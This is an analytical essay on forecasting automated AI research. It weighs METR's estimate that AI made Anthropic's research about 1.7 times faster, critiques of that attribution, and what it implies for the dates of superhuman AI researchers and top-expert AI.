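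"Labour speed" here means what Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls "serial labor acceleration". A fourfold acceleration is AI help worth as much as having every employee do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Hiring four times as many people would be worth much less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

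### Why the August model gave this under 4%

Even Kokotajlo's August distribution gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 or more in November, and his inputs roughly explain why. He put coding uplift at 2 in August and expected (uplift − 1) to double every five months, which gives an uplift of about 2.5 in November. By Cotra's two steps, that speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.3. A factor of 1.7 requires an uplift of 5.8, which Kokotajlo's trend reaches in late July 2027.

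This leaves out research taste, which adds to progress in the full model. A simulated run could therefore reach 1.7 by November if AI's taste was already good.

A result with a 4% probability can be bad luck, but it is also evidence against the model. Suppose a forecaster had given 10% weight to some rival model under which an acceleration this large had a 30% chance. Once the acceleration is established, the rival's weight rises to

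(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in the model's parameters and structure, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions.

### Keeping the simulations that match

A forecaster can revise a simulation model's forecast without rebuilding the model. The group kept only the simulated histories from the AI Futures Model in which AI-attributable acceleration matched METR's estimate, then used them to forecast the date of SAR.

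In the earlier nine-case uplift example, the median date for the Automated Coder (AC) was May 2028. If the forecaster now learns that uplift in mid-November 2026 is at least 3.5, that rules out the six cases in which it is still below 3. Only the three that started from an uplift of 3 in August remain.

| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift in May 2026 | Uplift in November 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
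| 3.5 months | 2.1 | 4.6 | July 2027 |
| 5 months | 2.3 | 4.0 | December 2027 |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 3.6 | October 2028 |

The median is now December 2027, five months earlier than before. But if the forecaster also learns that uplift was already 2.5 in May, the date moves to October 2028, because uplift has grown slowly since then and only the slowest case fits both measurements.

The same thing happened in the real model. Conditioning on an acceleration of 1.7 in November gave a median SAR date of February 2027. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because most of the histories that met the November condition had a higher acceleration in May.

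February 2027 was three months away, and METR had reported that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. In the typical surviving history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The filter favors such histories because good taste is one of the few ways the model can produce so much acceleration so early. If something the model leaves out caused the real acceleration, the surviving histories match the November figure for the wrong reason and will give the wrong date.

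Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a known fact. A more careful method keeps every history but gives more weight to those that make METR's findings likely:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the findings if acceleration is at least 1.7 ÷ chance of them if it is lower)

An August probability of 4% means odds of 4 to 96. If METR's findings were five times as likely under high acceleration as under low, the probability rises to 17%. If they were 20 times as likely, it rises to 45%. Because of the redactions, outsiders have little basis for choosing between 5 and 20, so two forecasters who start from the same August model can reach very different estimates.

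### The November dates

Lifland and colleagues set several simpler estimates beside the filtered model.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Same, also filtered on 1.2 in May | Later |
| Research taste, extended at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
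| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff's self-reported labour uplift, extended | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's small model of the feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |

The research-taste estimate gives two dates because the group ran it both with and without uncertainty in the parameters. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, so even someone who rejects the idea of a feedback loop could accept it. The estimate based on uplift per ECI point gives December if the self-reports are accurate and July if AI did almost nothing for research a year earlier, because that would imply steeper growth since then. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement.

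The hand calculation from August also gives earlier dates with the new data. Staff-reported uplift rose from 4 in April to about 12 in October. If the two figures are comparable, (uplift − 1) doubled every 3.2 months. In August, Kokotajlo discounted the April report heavily, counting at most a third of the reported gain. Counting a third of October's gain gives an uplift of 4.7. Uplift would then reach 20, the level he requires for AC, in June 2027 at the new doubling time or in October 2027 at his old one. The same method gave May 2028 in August.

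The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

### Behind the scenario and ahead of it

In the summer of 2026, the group estimated that real events were moving at about 75% of the speed of *AI 2027*. In November, it calculated that AI-attributable acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the summer figure averages many indicators over more than a year, while the November figure covers one indicator at one point in time.

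A five-month lead after 19 months is a pace of about 1.26. Suppose the grade has six equally weighted categories that all stood at 0.75, and only uplift changes. The average rises to 0.84, and the rescaled date for AC moves from August 2027 to early May. Scenario grading therefore changes much less than the filtered model does, which protects it from a bad measurement but makes it slow to react if acceleration really is the indicator that determines the rest.

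The size of the lead is uncertain too. *AI 2027* forecast that AI would make algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and in the story they improve four times as fast in March 2027. If algorithms account for half of progress, an overall acceleration of 1.7 times means algorithms are improving 2.4 times as fast. The scenario reaches that rate around late January 2027, so reality is two or three months ahead. With METR's estimate for all developers, the same calculation puts reality near the middle of 2026 in the story, about five months behind. Whether reality is ahead of the scenario therefore depends on which of the two METR estimates is used.

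AI research appears to have accelerated earlier than in the scenario, while benchmark results have come later. In the scenario, AI speeds research up this much only once it can do very long tasks unaided. If the acceleration is real, companies are getting it from systems that still need a lot of human direction, so the scenario was wrong about how research speed depends on AI autonomy. A forecaster could then expect full automation either to bring an even larger speedup than in the scenario or to be further away than today's acceleration suggests.

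### How much of the speedup AI caused

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. One of his main objections is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast as usual even if AI helped no more than before, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Tadepalli thinks this extra growth is very likely because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run.

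On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.24 is 31% of a doubling. That is more than the 20% METR assigns to everything except AI, but it leaves a factor of 1.6 for AI if nothing else contributed. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI's help. If each contributes a factor of 1.24, their combined factor is 1.54, well below METR's central estimate but inside its plausible range. His objection is therefore strongest when combined with doubt about the doubling itself.

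It also raises a question of definition. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, and that led Anthropic to buy compute for more experiments, then AI is partly responsible for the result. But chips cost money and take time to build, so a speedup that depends on buying more of them can't compound as quickly as one that comes from software alone.

He also objects that the required labour speed is implausibly high. He had earlier shown that a sevenfold speedup would give an overall acceleration of about 1.6 in Greenblatt's model. By his calculation, a company with that speedup would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade. The reports of twelvefold productivity come from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. Tadepalli suspects that people who call themselves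 12 times as productive would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

He prefers the factor of about 1.3 that he derived from OpenAI's survey. That factor leaves out GPT-5.2's contribution and gives an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. Kwa (2026) reaches a higher figure from Anthropic's output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and no wordier, every economic model he tried gives a researcher speedup of more than 2 from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

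In the table above, a speedup of 2 gives an overall acceleration of about 1.2, and a speedup of 4 gives only 1.5. The independent evidence on researchers' productivity therefore supports some acceleration from AI, but not clearly 1.7. The support for 1.7 comes from the capability index, METR's attribution and the staff polls, and the evidence for the attribution is mostly redacted.

dprkay points to hiring as another possible cause. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, one of them as the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the label "non-AI factor".

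### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI now drives AI progress, other companies with similar systems should be speeding up too. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, a Decrypt article from October 2026, describes a report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

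A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November. The speedup may have begun after the period the October report covers. AI could also contribute a great deal while progress stays on its old trend, if the work would otherwise have required many more staff or was getting harder anyway. Unlike the remark, the October report is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight until the lab publishes newer figures.

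Tadepalli also argues from Google's recent success. Six months earlier, Google's best public model was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by November its new Gemini models had nearly caught up. If better internal AI decided who led, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. He accepts that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with models they haven't released, which would make the comparison of public models weaker evidence.

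Naam raises a different challenge, based on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. The 80% time horizons there are a small fraction of those expected from benchmark scores, and OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. If AC required an 80% horizon of one working month, the lowest requirement Kokotajlo considered in December 2025, OpenAI's horizon would have to double almost ten times. Even at one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR measures on its test tasks, AC would arrive in the summer of 2029. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing more slowly than METR's rate.

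This challenges the extrapolation from present help to full automation, which most of the November methods depend on. It doesn't directly contradict METR's finding, because an AI that can work alone for only 12 minutes at a time can still save its user a lot of effort. Naam uses very little data from Anthropic, because the company has published less than OpenAI has, and Anthropic may be further ahead. Comparable figures from Anthropic on how long its AI works unaided would do more to settle this disagreement than another benchmark.

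### From automated research to everything else

Even if SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI may not follow soon. The AI Futures Model assumes that getting from SAR to TED-AI mostly takes more AI research. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines usually reject this assumption, because skills in other fields may depend on data that has to be collected in the outside world. METR studied only AI research at one company, so its findings give people with long timelines no reason to change their minds.

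The forecast for TED-AI depends heavily on this step. Suppose SAR has a 75% chance of arriving before 2028. A 35–65% chance of TED-AI by the same date then requires a 47–87% chance that TED-AI follows before the deadline if SAR does arrive in time. Someone who accepts the argument about SAR but puts that conditional chance at 20% gets a 15% chance of TED-AI.

Davidson (2026) separates the two questions more formally in *Updates from METR report*. He updated strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration depends on a loop with three links.

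- Better AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did, because labour grew so much while the capability index rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress.
- More labour increases total research effort, unless experiments become the bottleneck. He revised this link only slightly. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It leaves open whether compute will cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
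- More research effort produces better AI. He revised this link upwards a little, since some of the late-2025 acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier.

Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI supplied the labour has to strengthen the third link instead, unless hiring or experiment compute grew much faster than before. Tadepalli proposes this exception, so the amount of compute Anthropic spent on experiments matters to both arguments. Davidson also suggests that some of the best algorithms may work only at larger scales, and that researchers may need ever larger training runs to find them. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them.

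Davidson is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that there will be an accelerating loop, and thinks it "could still go either way". But progress would become much faster once AI automated research, even if the pace didn't keep accelerating.

### How far to move, and when

A survey doesn't reflect new evidence until someone runs it again. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its AGI dates in April and May, before the METR assessment. Until the next survey, the only outside opinions come from individuals who choose to publish them, and people who have just changed their minds are more likely to publish than people who haven't. Tadepalli complains that the revisions are "suspiciously asymmetric".

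Mowshowitz, who collected many of these reactions, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast to superintelligence by 2030.

Mowshowitz also argues that much of the November revision was overdue. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, whereas Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the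 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Outsiders couldn't have used the private figures, but the 1.5 speedup was public by late September. On the group's own definitions, it was already unusually high for the August model, whose central inputs imply about 1.3 for November. Rerunning the filter in September with a wide margin of error would have moved the forecast date for SAR earlier and left a smaller revision for November.
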